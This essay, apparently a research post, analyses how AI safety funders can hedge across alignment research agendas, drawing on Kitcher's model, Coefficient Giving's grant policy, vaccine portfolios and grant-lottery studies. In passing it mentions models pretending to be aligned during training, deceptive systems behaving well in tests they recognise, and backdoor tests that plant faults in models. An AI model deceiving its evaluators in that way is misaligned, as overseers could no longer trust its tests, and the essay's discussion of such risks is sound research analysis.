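Kitcher doesn't think science needs an actual planner. He imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to get the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, which gives chemists a selfish reason to leave a crowded method.

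With the same numbers as before, if all 100 chemists use method I, each has a 0.52 per cent chance of winning the prize. The first to switch would have a 0.59 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until the split is 91 to 9, when nobody can gain by moving. The community's probability of success is then 0.552, so ambition raises it by just under half as much as the planner does.

Ambition doesn't achieve more than this, because each chemist considers their own share of the prize and ignores how much they add to the community's chance of success. At 91 to 9, one more person on method II would raise that chance by about 0.005, and one more on method I by only 0.002. Ambition works much better when methods respond quickly to labour. If *k* is 0.1, the prize-seekers settle at 68 to 32 and succeed with probability 0.887, compared with 0.894 for the best split. This is the case Kitcher had in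 mind when he argued that low motives could serve science almost as well as a wise ruler.

Ambition can completely fail to spread researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass. If it takes 30 people to get the most out of a method and all 100 are on method I, anyone who switches alone cuts their chance of the prize from 0.6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can take the whole group along. If ten people move together, each has a chance of almost 0.8 per cent, and others then have a reason to follow. A funder can do the same by paying for ten posts on a neglected agenda at once, even if the ten people have never met.

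The prize also works only if everyone recognises the same winner. De Langhe and Greiff objected that scientists with different standards may not agree on one. In alignment, researchers may also have to wait a long time to find out who was right, and until then they will get credit for whatever their colleagues or employers happen to admire.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example of a large funder that hedges as a matter of policy. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, explained its policy of worldview diversification in 2016. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving.

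He compared handing out malaria nets with campaigns that press companies to stop caging hens. A net charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns spared more than 200 hens for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25 per cent better for two years, the campaigns produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for one cent. They therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if hens' lives matter as much as people's, and no good at all if hens don't suffer in a morally relevant way. It would be quite a coincidence if the true value of a hen fell within the narrow range that makes the two causes roughly equal.

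Karnofsky himself also stated the case against diversifying. If one worldview is probably far better than the others, a funder could put all its money behind its best guess. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a philanthropist whose grants all fail suffers nothing comparable.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for spreading the money anyway. Some concern how much good it can be expected to do, and another concerns fairness between people with different values. If these people could make a deal before finding out which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rough figures, the rich person would accomplish half as much by their own standards, while everyone else would be far better off.

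He also pointed out that a funder needs years to hire specialists and learn a field. A funder that works in several causes now can expand quickly in any of them if it later changes its mind. It can also advise donors who don't share its best guess.

The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, covers four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It still makes the case against diversifying, comparing the funder to an investor who would buy only one stock if they knew it would win. But it now treats moral disagreement as the best reason for spreading the money. On this view, there may be no common scale for comparing a spared hen with a saved child, so the funder divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. Coefficient Giving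 accepts that it will fail to do the most good by any single standard and acknowledges that many philosophers would dispute the premise.

One decision shows the policy in practice. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced $1 billion for programmes chosen by GiveWell, which looks for health charities with strong evidence behind them. The earlier commitment for the year was $175 million. Coefficient Giving increased it mainly because it expected much more money in future and wanted to spend faster. It also wanted its last dollar to do about as much good through GiveWell as through its own health grants. Its leaders disagreed about whether the increase was also a hedge. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, saw GiveWell's safer, well-tested programmes as a modest further form of worldview diversification, while Otis Reid,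 who leads the global health work, thought the comparison of last dollars already covered this.

### Should a donor who wants to do the most good diversify?

A donor with $1,000 who thinks one charity is slightly better than another has no obvious reason to split the money. The sum is too small to use up either charity's best opportunities, so every dollar given to the second charity does slightly less good in expectation. Splitting the money makes the donor more confident of having helped somebody, but that confidence benefits only the donor.

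A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference can even choose the worse grant. Suppose that without any grant, the world ends up with 10 units of good if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Grant A adds 10 units either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Grant B adds 1 unit for heads and 21 for tails, for a total of 11 or 21. A cautious donor may choose A because it is sure to add 10 units. But B gives the world an even chance of 21 or 11 units, while A gives it an even chance of 20 or 10, so a donor who cares more about the world than about their own record should choose B.

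Big funders can answer this objection without appealing to caution, because they give so much that extra money in one cause does less good. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money might do only twice the good once a funder was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a certain sum does X good in nine of them and 5X in the best one. If Karnofsky's guess holds, a funder with ten such sums can do 10X good by putting them all into the best worldview, or 14X by putting one into each.

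Karnofsky also doubted his own estimates. He imagined that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, without knowing which ones. If each of the ten is equally likely to be either one, spreading the money does about 1,011X of good on average, compared with about 208X for putting it all into the apparent favourite.

This argument depends on diminishing returns as well as doubt. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the favourite would yield about 1,040X and again come out slightly ahead. Doubt also supports spreading by making a large gap between options less believable. Karnofsky distrusted his method of calculation enough to think that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. He conceded that if one worldview's opportunities were better by orders of magnitude, diminishing returns probably couldn't make up for the difference.

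Kitcher's planner wants the highest chance of finding the structure and divides the researchers only because each extra person on one method adds less than the one before. This reasoning doesn't depend on caution, so a funder can accept the whole argument against nervous donors and still pay for several alignment agendas.

But a funder doesn't have to divide its own grants the way it wants the whole field divided. Suppose other employers already pay for 90 people on method I and nobody on method II, and a funder can pay for ten more. Putting all ten on method II gives the field a 0.555 chance of success, while putting five on each gives 0.539. The funder does best by putting all its money into method II, even though it thinks method I is twice as promising. If it diversified its own grants, it could end up funding more of the work that AI companies already pay for.

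### From causes to alignment agendas

Worldview diversification spreads money across causes, so a funder could follow it and still spend its entire alignment budget on one agenda. Only some of the reasons for it apply to choosing among alignment agendas. Malaria nets can save children whether or not campaigns for hen welfare succeed, and a philosopher may doubt that the two results can be compared. Interpretability and scalable oversight mostly serve the same purpose, so the success of one can make the other less necessary. The argument about fairness between people with different values applies only where agendas have different goals. Diminishing returns and the chance to change course later are good reasons to diversify across both causes and agendas.

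The funder hedges within AI safety too. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the organization was "spreading our bets" and had no single theory of how to make AI go well. The best public record of how it spread them across research agendas is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a request for proposals that closed in April 2025. It offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Researchers could start with a 300-word expression of interest, and people new to the field were welcome.

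The request listed 21 research areas in five groups: attacking models to expose their weaknesses; sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training; interpretability, or seeing inside models; principled ways to predict what a model will do; and alternatives that didn't fit elsewhere. Within interpretability, the funder wanted to support methods other than sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. This was a deliberate hedge against a fashion, and it came months before Google DeepMind's team publicly changed direction.

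The funder marked eight areas as favourites and set a higher bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". It wanted moonshots because all the approaches under discussion might prove insufficient for superintelligent systems, yet its higher bar made them one of the hardest areas to get funding for. The higher bar is defensible, since anyone can promise a radical new approach and few people can judge one. But it leaves the hedge weakest in the situation where the other bets would all fail together. Most of the other areas study large language models, and many of them would lose value together if the most dangerous systems worked differently.

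Open Philanthropy described the list as biased towards areas its evaluators knew and warned that it was not an objective ranking. In explaining why it wanted conceptual work, it said that reasoning well about which approaches show the most promise is extremely challenging. It gave priority to applications within the list but was willing to fund some work outside it, which gives researchers with a different view a chance at funding.

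Partly because of the request, Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth a total of $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Berger also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees like subcontractors. He saw value in funding any opportunity that is cost-effective enough, whether or not it fits a plan, because this keeps a funder open to what grantees know. But he also wanted staff to take responsibility for whole problems and pursue more ambitious goals, and he expected the right balance to vary between areas. A funder that takes whatever is cost-effective enough gives up some control over the hedge, because if nearly all the good applications come from one agenda, its portfolio will be concentrated there.

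Since then the bets have become larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was four times the budget of the 2025 request. A large grant can give an agenda its critical mass, but it also makes more of the hedge depend on one team's judgement. Coefficient Giving also hedges on when AI will transform the world. One team plans for the possibility that this will happen within a few years, while the others spread their work over several possible timelines.

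### Choosing research grants as a portfolio

Some funders choose research projects by calculating what a whole set of grants is worth. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* describes how this was done at CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development. In 2018 CEPI reviewed 16 early projects that used five types of vaccine technology. They would have cost $390 million in total, and between $6 million and $65 million each. The analysts looked for the most valuable set within a budget of $140 million. A funder who pays for projects in order of rank can get a worse set, because an expensive project near the top may use up money that would have paid for two good alternatives.

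Such a funder may also back several projects that could all fail for the same reason. The US government faced this problem in May 2020, when it launched Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid-19 vaccine as fast as possible. In an early draft of their study of the programme, D'Souza and Snyder use 2022 estimates by Athey and colleagues for 20 vaccine candidates. The four most likely to succeed each had a 29 per cent chance. If they had been independent, the chance that at least one worked would have been 75 per cent. But three of them used the same technology, an inactivated virus, and would probably have failed together if it didn't work against Covid-19. Accounting for this lowers the chance to 63 per cent.

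Replacing one of the three with a candidate based on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make part of the virus, raised the total to 66 per cent. The new candidate had only a 22 per cent chance of success by itself, and no approved vaccine had used the technology. It improved the portfolio because it was likely to fail for different reasons from the other two. Companies left to themselves might not have chosen this mix. D’Souza and Snyder draw on a model by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani, in which researchers overcrowd the most promising areas for much the same reason as Kitcher's prize-seekers.

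The programme planned a deliberate hedge. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, explained with Hepburn in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020) that it would back two candidates on each of four technologies, or "platforms". The planners wanted protection against failures of safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and timing. They also thought that different vaccines might suit different groups, such as children and older adults.

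To enter the portfolio, a vaccine candidate needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting large trials in 2020 and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The government also paid companies to prepare factories before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked.

In the end the programme sponsored six candidates on three platforms. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that four of the six won approval in the United States. Pfizer and Moderna, which both used messenger RNA, completed their trials in ten months, whereas developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Deliveries fell behind schedule, and only 63 million doses had gone out by the end of January 2021, but by one estimate the programme's vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States in their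 first ten months of use. The budget was about $18 billion by most accounts, less than the pandemic was forecast to cost the country in a single day.

The programme's success supports hedging, especially because a planner who picked the candidates with the best individual odds would have left out the messenger RNA vaccines, which became the most widely used in the country. But this is only one success, and people remember it because it worked. Four approvals out of six also suggest the problem was easier than it looked beforehand, so a narrower portfolio might have been enough.

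### What is different about alignment

The vaccine planners could find out which of their bets had succeeded. They gave each vaccine a trial with 30,000 to 50,000 participants and agreed with the companies to measure results in the same way, so that they could compare the vaccines. By 30 January 2021, five of the six candidates had reached these large trials, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Alignment researchers have no equivalent trial for systems much more capable than today's, and a deceptive system might behave well in any test it recognised.

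The science behind Warp Speed was also further along. The Federation of American Scientists recommends copying the program only where the fundamental research already exists and needs to be developed for a specific use at scale. Even the two novel platforms had years of study behind them. D'Souza and colleagues add that when a problem isn't urgent, a funder can save money by trying the best idea first and paying for the next only if it fails, which also lets later projects learn from earlier ones. They think cancer research may suit this slower approach, because its discoveries have to build on each other. Alignment has a similar shortage of basic science, but people who expect transformative AI within a few years don't believe they have time to try one agenda after another.

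Kitcher's calculation also assumes that everyone can tell a correct structure from an incorrect one as soon as a method produces it. In the part of his paper on choosing between theories, he makes the "very optimistic" assumption that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, but he acknowledges that clever people may be able to keep a false theory looking plausible.

Suppose that both teams in the 67 to 33 split always produce something that looks like an answer, and that the field uses method I's answer unless it can recognise that method II's is the right one. If it never can, the 33 people on method II contribute nothing, and the chance of success is 0.444, compared with 0.519 if everyone worked on method I. The hedge does better only if the field would recognise a correct answer from method II more than 52 per cent of the time. Being able to use both methods together would weaken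 this result, but only if the false answer did no harm.

A funder who hedges in alignment therefore has a reason to pay for ways of comparing agendas as well as the agendas themselves. The 2025 request included some of these: standard tasks for comparing interpretability methods, and "backdoor" tests, in which researchers secretly train a model to misbehave in certain circumstances and then check whether safety methods can find or remove the fault. Backdoor tests are probably the closest thing alignment has to the vaccine trials, because the people running them know the right answer. But a method that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise on their own.

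## Whether a funder can tell which approaches deserve money

To hedge, a funder needs a list of approaches and rough odds for each. Getting the odds wrong does less harm than leaving an approach off the list. In the earlier example of 100 researchers and two methods, the best split gave a 0.588 chance of success. If the funder thinks the weaker method is half as promising as it is, they put about 85 people on the better method and the chance falls to 0.569. If the funder has never heard of the weaker method, all 100 work on the better one and the chance is 0.519.

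Critics of planning doubt that any funder can draw up a good list of approaches to fund. Polanyi objected that the necessary knowledge is scattered among researchers. Some of it may also not exist yet, because next year's discoveries will open up lines of work that no one can describe today. Asking many people can partly solve the first problem, but not the second.

### A simulated funder that cannot see far

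In most models of how scientists divide their work, including Kitcher's, scientists choose their own projects. Avin (2019), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, objects that academics can mostly do only the research that somebody will pay for, and adds a funder to the model.

In his simulation, a research topic is a grid. Each square is a possible project, and neighbouring squares are similar projects. A square's height is the project's significance, meaning how much it would contribute if someone completed it today. The program scatters hills at random over flat ground and then places researchers at random, one for every 200 squares. Their grants last between two and seven years. When a grant ends, the researcher adds the square's height to the field's total and applies to move to the highest neighbouring square. Newcomers also apply, with proposals from anywhere on the grid,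 and about one in five candidates gets a grant.

At first the funder knows nothing about the heights. Each project reveals the squares within a distance of about two, which makes 21 squares, so at the start the funder can see at most about a tenth of the grid. Avin compares five rules for choosing among the candidates:

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Candidates on the highest squares, including squares no real funder could assess |
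| Estimated merit (the stand-in for peer review) | Candidates on the highest squares that the funder can see |
| Past funding | Researchers who already have grants, with no newcomers |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random |
| Triage | Half by estimated merit, half by lottery among candidates the funder cannot assess |

Discoveries then change the landscape in three ways. A completed project's value drops to zero, because only the first discovery counts. A major discovery also lowers the squares around it, since similar work is no longer new. It also opens a new avenue of research, adding a hill at a random location. Each run covers 50 years, and Avin averages five runs for each rule.

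An earlier version of the paper, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* (2016), compares a small grid of 50 by 50 squares with a large one of 500 by 500. On the small grid, estimated merit, past funding and the lottery performed about equally well. The lottery did slightly worse because it didn't use helpful information about past successes. Estimated merit did a little worse than renewing everyone's grants. Avin suggests this was because it crowded researchers onto the most promising hill, where one group's breakthrough devalued everyone else's work. On the large grid, the lottery did much better than the others, because new hills usually appeared where the funder couldn't see them, and a funder that chose by estimated merit never paid anyone to go there.

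That comparison was flawed because the large grid also had fewer researchers for its size, which would by itself limit the funder's view. The 2019 version keeps the number of researchers per square constant and lets the funder see further. The lottery still beat estimated merit on grids of 100 by 100 and larger. With all three kinds of change switched on, the lottery and triage did about as well on large grids as perfect foresight. Presumably, knowing a project's current value helps less when that value may change before the grant ends. When the only change was that a project's value dropped to zero on completion, perfect foresight did best.

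The lottery kept its lead when the funder could see two or three squares from each project. When the funder could see farther, estimated merit caught up, but triage still did better than estimated merit, even at four or five squares.

### Picking winners is not hedging

None of these rules depends on where other researchers are already working, except through what their projects reveal. A funder that hedged would sometimes reject a high square because ten people were already working next to it. Avin's funder never does this, so his results don't test hedging, though they are evidence against picking winners.

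Triage comes closest, because it reserves half the money for work unlike anything the field has tried. Its success suggests that a funder can spread its bets without knowing how valuable each one is, since a reviewer can recognise that a proposal is unusual without knowing whether it will succeed. Avin doubts that a real funding scheme could measure diversity, but doing so is probably easier in alignment than in a subject such as cancer research, because alignment is small enough for *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* to list its research agendas.

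Avin's measure of success, much like Michelini and Osorio's average, is poorly suited to judging a hedge. He adds up the significance of everything the field discovers, so many moderately useful discoveries can outscore the one method the field needs. A lottery might look better or worse if judged by the chance of finding that method, but we can't tell which from the published totals.

### How reviewers score unusual proposals

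Avin bases the funder's short sight partly on a field experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They took over the first stage of a grant competition at a medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

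To measure novelty, a professional librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. The team compared novelty with 689 of the 2,130 scores. These were the scores for proposals from inside the university, whose authors' publication records the team had. With those records and other features of the proposals held constant, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

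The choice of reviewers also mattered. Reviewers gave lower marks to proposals close to their own expertise, by about one point across the whole range. When the team ranked the proposals using only marks from the reviewers with the closest expertise, proposals moved by an average of about 32 places out of 150.

Nobody knows how good the proposals really were. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misjudge work that goes beyond what they know, but accept that very novel projects may turn out worse on average. The experiment is also weaker evidence for Avin's grid than he supposes. Its novelty scale is a ranking, so a proposal at 70 is more novel than about 70 per cent of the others, which could be true even if most of its content were familiar. Avin appears to read the scale as the share of a proposal's keywords that are new, and uses this to work out how similar projects are when they sit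 one, two or three squares apart. The experiment supports the idea that funders see unusual work poorly, but it doesn't support any particular number of squares as the limit of what they can see.

A funder that hedges but relies on reviewers' scores will probably give its most unusual agendas odds that are too low. This does little harm as long as those agendas still get some money. The danger is that low scores will put them below the cut-off for funding, which has the same effect as if the funder had never heard of them.

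### Equal shares instead of a lottery

Avin's lottery also benefits a lot from an assumption about newcomers. In the model, anyone who fails to win a grant leaves the field at once, and the replacement may propose something completely different. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, considers this unrealistic because most new scientists train in existing laboratories and start with their teachers' projects. He also thinks Avin overlooked the obvious alternative of giving every researcher a small, steady amount.

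In Sakamoto's model, 20 scientists explore a grid of 101 by 101 squares. A proportion *p* of the money goes to the five who discovered most in the last round. The rest either goes to five lottery winners or is divided equally among all 20, which Sakamoto calls baseline funding. Scientists leave only after doing no research for two rounds in a row. With probability *q*, a replacement comes from a different discipline and starts on a random square. Otherwise, the replacement starts on an existing scientist's square.

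When every newcomer came from outside, as in Avin's model, combining competition with either a lottery or equal shares worked best, and the choice between the two made little difference. Equal shares did clearly better than the lottery when *q* was below 0.2, and the lottery did slightly better above that. Sakamoto ran each setting 1,000 times, compared with Avin's five.

Steady money helps because it lets people survive in places that don't look promising yet. If *α* is the chance that a scientist who wins nothing by competition does no research in a given round, then that scientist lasts on average

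(1 + *α*) / *α*²

rounds before leaving. Suppose 40 per cent of the money goes by competition. Under the lottery, *α* is about 0.75, and the scientist lasts about three rounds. Under equal shares, *α* is about 0.22, and the scientist lasts about 25 rounds, which is often long enough to reach a new hill.

If alignment resembles Sakamoto's closed disciplines, a funder worried about its own judgement should pay some people steadily for years instead of awarding short grants by lottery. Nobody has measured *q* for alignment, but newcomers who learn the work from established mentors would count as insiders. Sakamoto admits, however, that equal shares may be too small to pay for any research. A modest salary can support a theorist but won't cover the computing costs of experiments on large models.

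### What real lotteries have shown

Pure lotteries are rare. Most funders that use chance first reject weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest, which is called a partial lottery. As of January 2025, several of the largest public agencies, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had explored the idea without adopting it, according to the review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

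One reason to try it is that panels can't reliably tell good proposals apart. Sakamoto cites an Australian study by Graves and colleagues, who resampled the review panels' scores 1,000 times to see how often each proposal would have won. Only 255 of the 620 funded proposals won every time.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) treats the lottery as a randomised trial, because chance decided who got the money. The study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and were cited at 1.06 times the rate, but the true figure for publications could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. The trial compares having a grant with not having one, so it can't show whether a lottery chooses better than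 a panel. But if winning a grant makes no visible difference to how much someone publishes, counting publications is a poor way to judge which grants were worth making.

A German funder, the Volkswagen Foundation, came closer to testing the panels themselves. In its Experiment! programme, a jury picked some of the vetted proposals and a lottery picked others. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, report that the two groups produced similar numbers of publications and patent applications. The grant winners also included more women and early-career researchers. A jury that could identify the best proposals should have done better than the lottery on publications or patent applications, unless these measures miss what matters.

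A partial lottery changed who applied for the British Academy's small grants in the humanities and social sciences. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent, from roughly 600 to more than 1,100 a round. About 60 per cent of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what the research has achieved.

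The clearest benefit of a lottery so far is that it can save time. Another German foundation, which funds new ideas in higher education, holds its lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 and funded 152 after review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.19 million in people's time, and that it would have cost €13.13 million if everyone who wanted to had sent a full proposal. Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred this process to an ordinary competition.

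None of these trials tests Avin's main claim. His lottery works because it funds projects that reviewers cannot assess, whereas a partial lottery normally draws only from proposals that reviewers have already approved. If a panel thinks an agenda is nonsense, proposals to pursue it won't enter such a draw. The trials also don't measure whether a field pursues more approaches as a result, which is what a funder who hedges would want to know.

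### Are many projects really impossible to judge?

Bedessem (2019) argues in *Should we fund research randomly?* that supporters of lotteries give up on judgement too early. Researchers share techniques, materials and questions across many fields, so he expects that most projects have a possible use that someone can identify. For example, in experiments published in 1941, George Beadle and Edward Tatum used a mould to study how genes relate to enzymes. They chose growth media that lacked certain vitamins, partly because food companies wanted a way to measure those vitamins. A geneticist and a food chemist could each have seen a use for the work, though perhaps not the same one. A small panel can miss such connections, so Bedessem suggests asking more people, by letting researchers, and perhaps outsiders, vote for the projects they want the agency to fund.

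This would help with scattered knowledge, but it would be a bad way to hedge in alignment. Interpretability tools are useful to many people who build or study AI systems, so interpretability would win plenty of votes. Agent foundations has fewer related fields and would probably lose. A hedger most needs to protect rare subjects whose researchers can't convince others of their value, and Bedessem concedes that some of these could disappear under his scheme.

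He is also right that the case for lotteries relies on an assumption about how research works. In Avin's model, new hills appear at random places, regardless of where the discoveries that caused them were made. If new lines of work instead tend to grow next to old ones, a funder that watches existing projects closely will be able to predict most of them. Avin himself warns against basing policy on one idealised model. Evidence from outside the models is also thin. Bedessem cites a 2018 review by Gläser and Velarde, which found that researchers had not established clear causal links between how funders give money and what scientists study.

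### How AI safety grantmakers find projects

Very few people evaluate AI safety grants. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving roughly estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending these grants full time. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and the grantmaker estimated that the total for 2026 would exceed $1 billion. That is about $17 million to $33 million per person. Polanyi's worry about scattered knowledge applies strongly to a group this small.

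Unlike Avin's funder, these grantmakers help shape the projects they fund. They may ask an applicant to propose a larger budget, suggest a new hire or make later payments depend on progress. They also practise what they call active grantmaking, in which they decide what the field lacks, sketch a project to supply it and look for someone to run it. MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, offers placements on Coefficient Giving's technical team. Its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how fellows there may do this work by assessing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interviewing outside experts, and trying to persuade researchers to take up neglected work. One of the team's programme officers has said that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for research, pitching agendas to promising people and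 steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

They search because for many activities nobody suitable applies. In late 2025, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team said that most of the things it would like to see had no significant project behind them, mainly for lack of promising applications. The examples included:

- policy work in important countries that other groups neglect
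- better specifications of how AI models should behave
- software to detect attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work
- tools to spot dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- a stronger system for reporting AI incidents
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty

A lottery can't help with any of these, because there are no proposals to draw. In Avin's model, newcomers bring ideas from every part of the grid. In practice, people mostly apply to do work that suits their training and helps their careers, and a new incident-reporting system may do neither. A funder that searches for such work can fill gaps that researchers' choices leave.

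But these are all gaps that the funder could already describe. Someone who wants countries to keep an AI treaty can work out that they will need a way to verify compliance, even if nobody yet knows how to build one. Nobody can work backwards from a goal to a research agenda whose central idea no one has had. Most of the examples also concern policy and security, where it is easier to say what is missing than in alignment research. The moonshots in the 2025 call for technical research are probably as close as a funder can get to searching for something it can't describe.

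Funders can still lengthen the list by searching. The former grantmaker found that spending a week or so on an area the team had noticed but never examined could turn up exciting opportunities. When Coefficient Giving recruits a founder, it reshapes the project around that person's strengths and views, so the result may differ from what the funder first imagined. But both kinds of discovery start with an area someone on the team had already thought of or a person the team could find.

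A funder depends on applicants to bring it ideas further from what it knows, and the shortage of staff makes that harder. The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. In 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free people for active grantmaking, although the head of the team would have preferred to do both. On Avin's grid, this change would let the funder see further, but it would also turn away people from the squares it still can't see. His results suggest that the funder needs both active grantmaking and open calls.

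Some observers doubt that the shortage of grantmakers is the real obstacle. One critic, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why, if grantmaking was so hard, his fund could move millions after a month or two of part-time investigation. The head of the governance team replied that some groups wanted money from other sources, some extra spending would be useful but fell below the funder's standard, and other groups were waiting for review. He added that finding founders takes far longer than answering applications. The funder's standards and choice of method therefore explain some of the funding gap, along with a lack of staff.

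The 2026 accounts also come from people who wanted to recruit more grantmakers, and they stress what grantmakers achieve. Their best public example is MATS. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the summer programme that became MATS, which was then a side project by students at Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year with about 100 people in each, and it reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. The grant was a very good bet on a programme that didn't yet look impressive. But the funder chose which grant to talk about, and it hasn't published a list of small grants that failed or of people it rejected who succeeded anyway.

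### What record would settle the question

A funder would have to start such a list before anyone knew the results. For every proposal, it would record whether the project arrived as an application, a renewal or an idea from its own staff. It would also keep each reviewer's score, a forecast of what the work would achieve and a note on how closely it resembled earlier grants. It would follow the rejected projects as well as the funded ones. Several years later, people who didn't know how each project had started would judge whether it had changed what other researchers or AI developers did.

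The funder could test its odds by setting aside part of the money for a lottery among proposals that reviewers disliked or couldn't assess, excluding only fraudulent or dangerous ones. If the reviewers' favourites did much better than the randomly chosen projects, the funder would have good reason to trust its scores. If the favourites did no better, the funder could spread its money more evenly and spend less time reviewing.

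Testing whether one way of choosing projects works better than another would take a lot of grants. Suppose one in ten projects picked by reviewers turns out to be important, and a funder wants to know whether another method doubles that rate. By the usual standards for a trial, the funder would need about 200 projects in each group, or 400 in total. Coefficient Giving made just over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, so a trial this size would use all of its grants for nearly two years. Several funders could pool their records, or one funder could start with small grants, where mistakes cost less.

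Testing the list itself is easier and needs no lottery. In 2030, researchers could pick the ten alignment agendas that had proved most useful, trace where each came from, and check them against the 21 areas in the 2025 call. If nearly all ten were on that list, or began as projects that grantmakers thought up, funders can see enough of the field to hedge well. If most came from people whom the funders had turned down or never heard of, funders should reserve more of their money for work they don't know how to judge.

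## Whether researchers or grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistake

People who judge agendas separately can correct each other only if they aren't all wrong for the same reason. If the most useful agendas of 2030 come from people whom funders turned down, for example, it will matter whether one funder or every funder rejected them. Likewise, a set of agendas protects a field only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Nobody has measured how strongly these misjudgments or failures are correlated in alignment, but simple arithmetic shows how much the correlation matters.

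### When judges err together

Suppose *n* people each estimate how promising an agenda is. Their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The group's average estimate is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *n* independent estimates divides their variance, a standard measure of scatter, by *n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the errors cancel out less and the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group's average is then only as precise as one from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people with independent errors.

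A group with correlation *r* can't count as more than 1/*r* independent people, however large it grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 researchers count as 3.3, and so would 2,000. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would help more than hiring another 1,800 researchers, because the original 200 would then count as 4.9.

A hedge doesn't quite need a good average, though. An unpopular agenda can survive if one person with enough time or money takes it up. Suppose a good agenda looks so unpromising that any one judge has an 80 per cent chance of dismissing it. The simplest way to add correlation is to assume that with probability *r* the whole group shares a single judgement, and that otherwise everyone judges independently. The chance that they all dismiss the agenda is then

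0.8*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.8^*n*

The table applies both formulas to three groups. The correlations are invented.

| Group | Assumed *r* | Independent judges it counts as | Chance that somebody backs the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76% |
| 8 grantmakers in one office | 0.6 | 1.5 | 45% |
| 3 separate funders | 0.1 | 2.5 | 46% |

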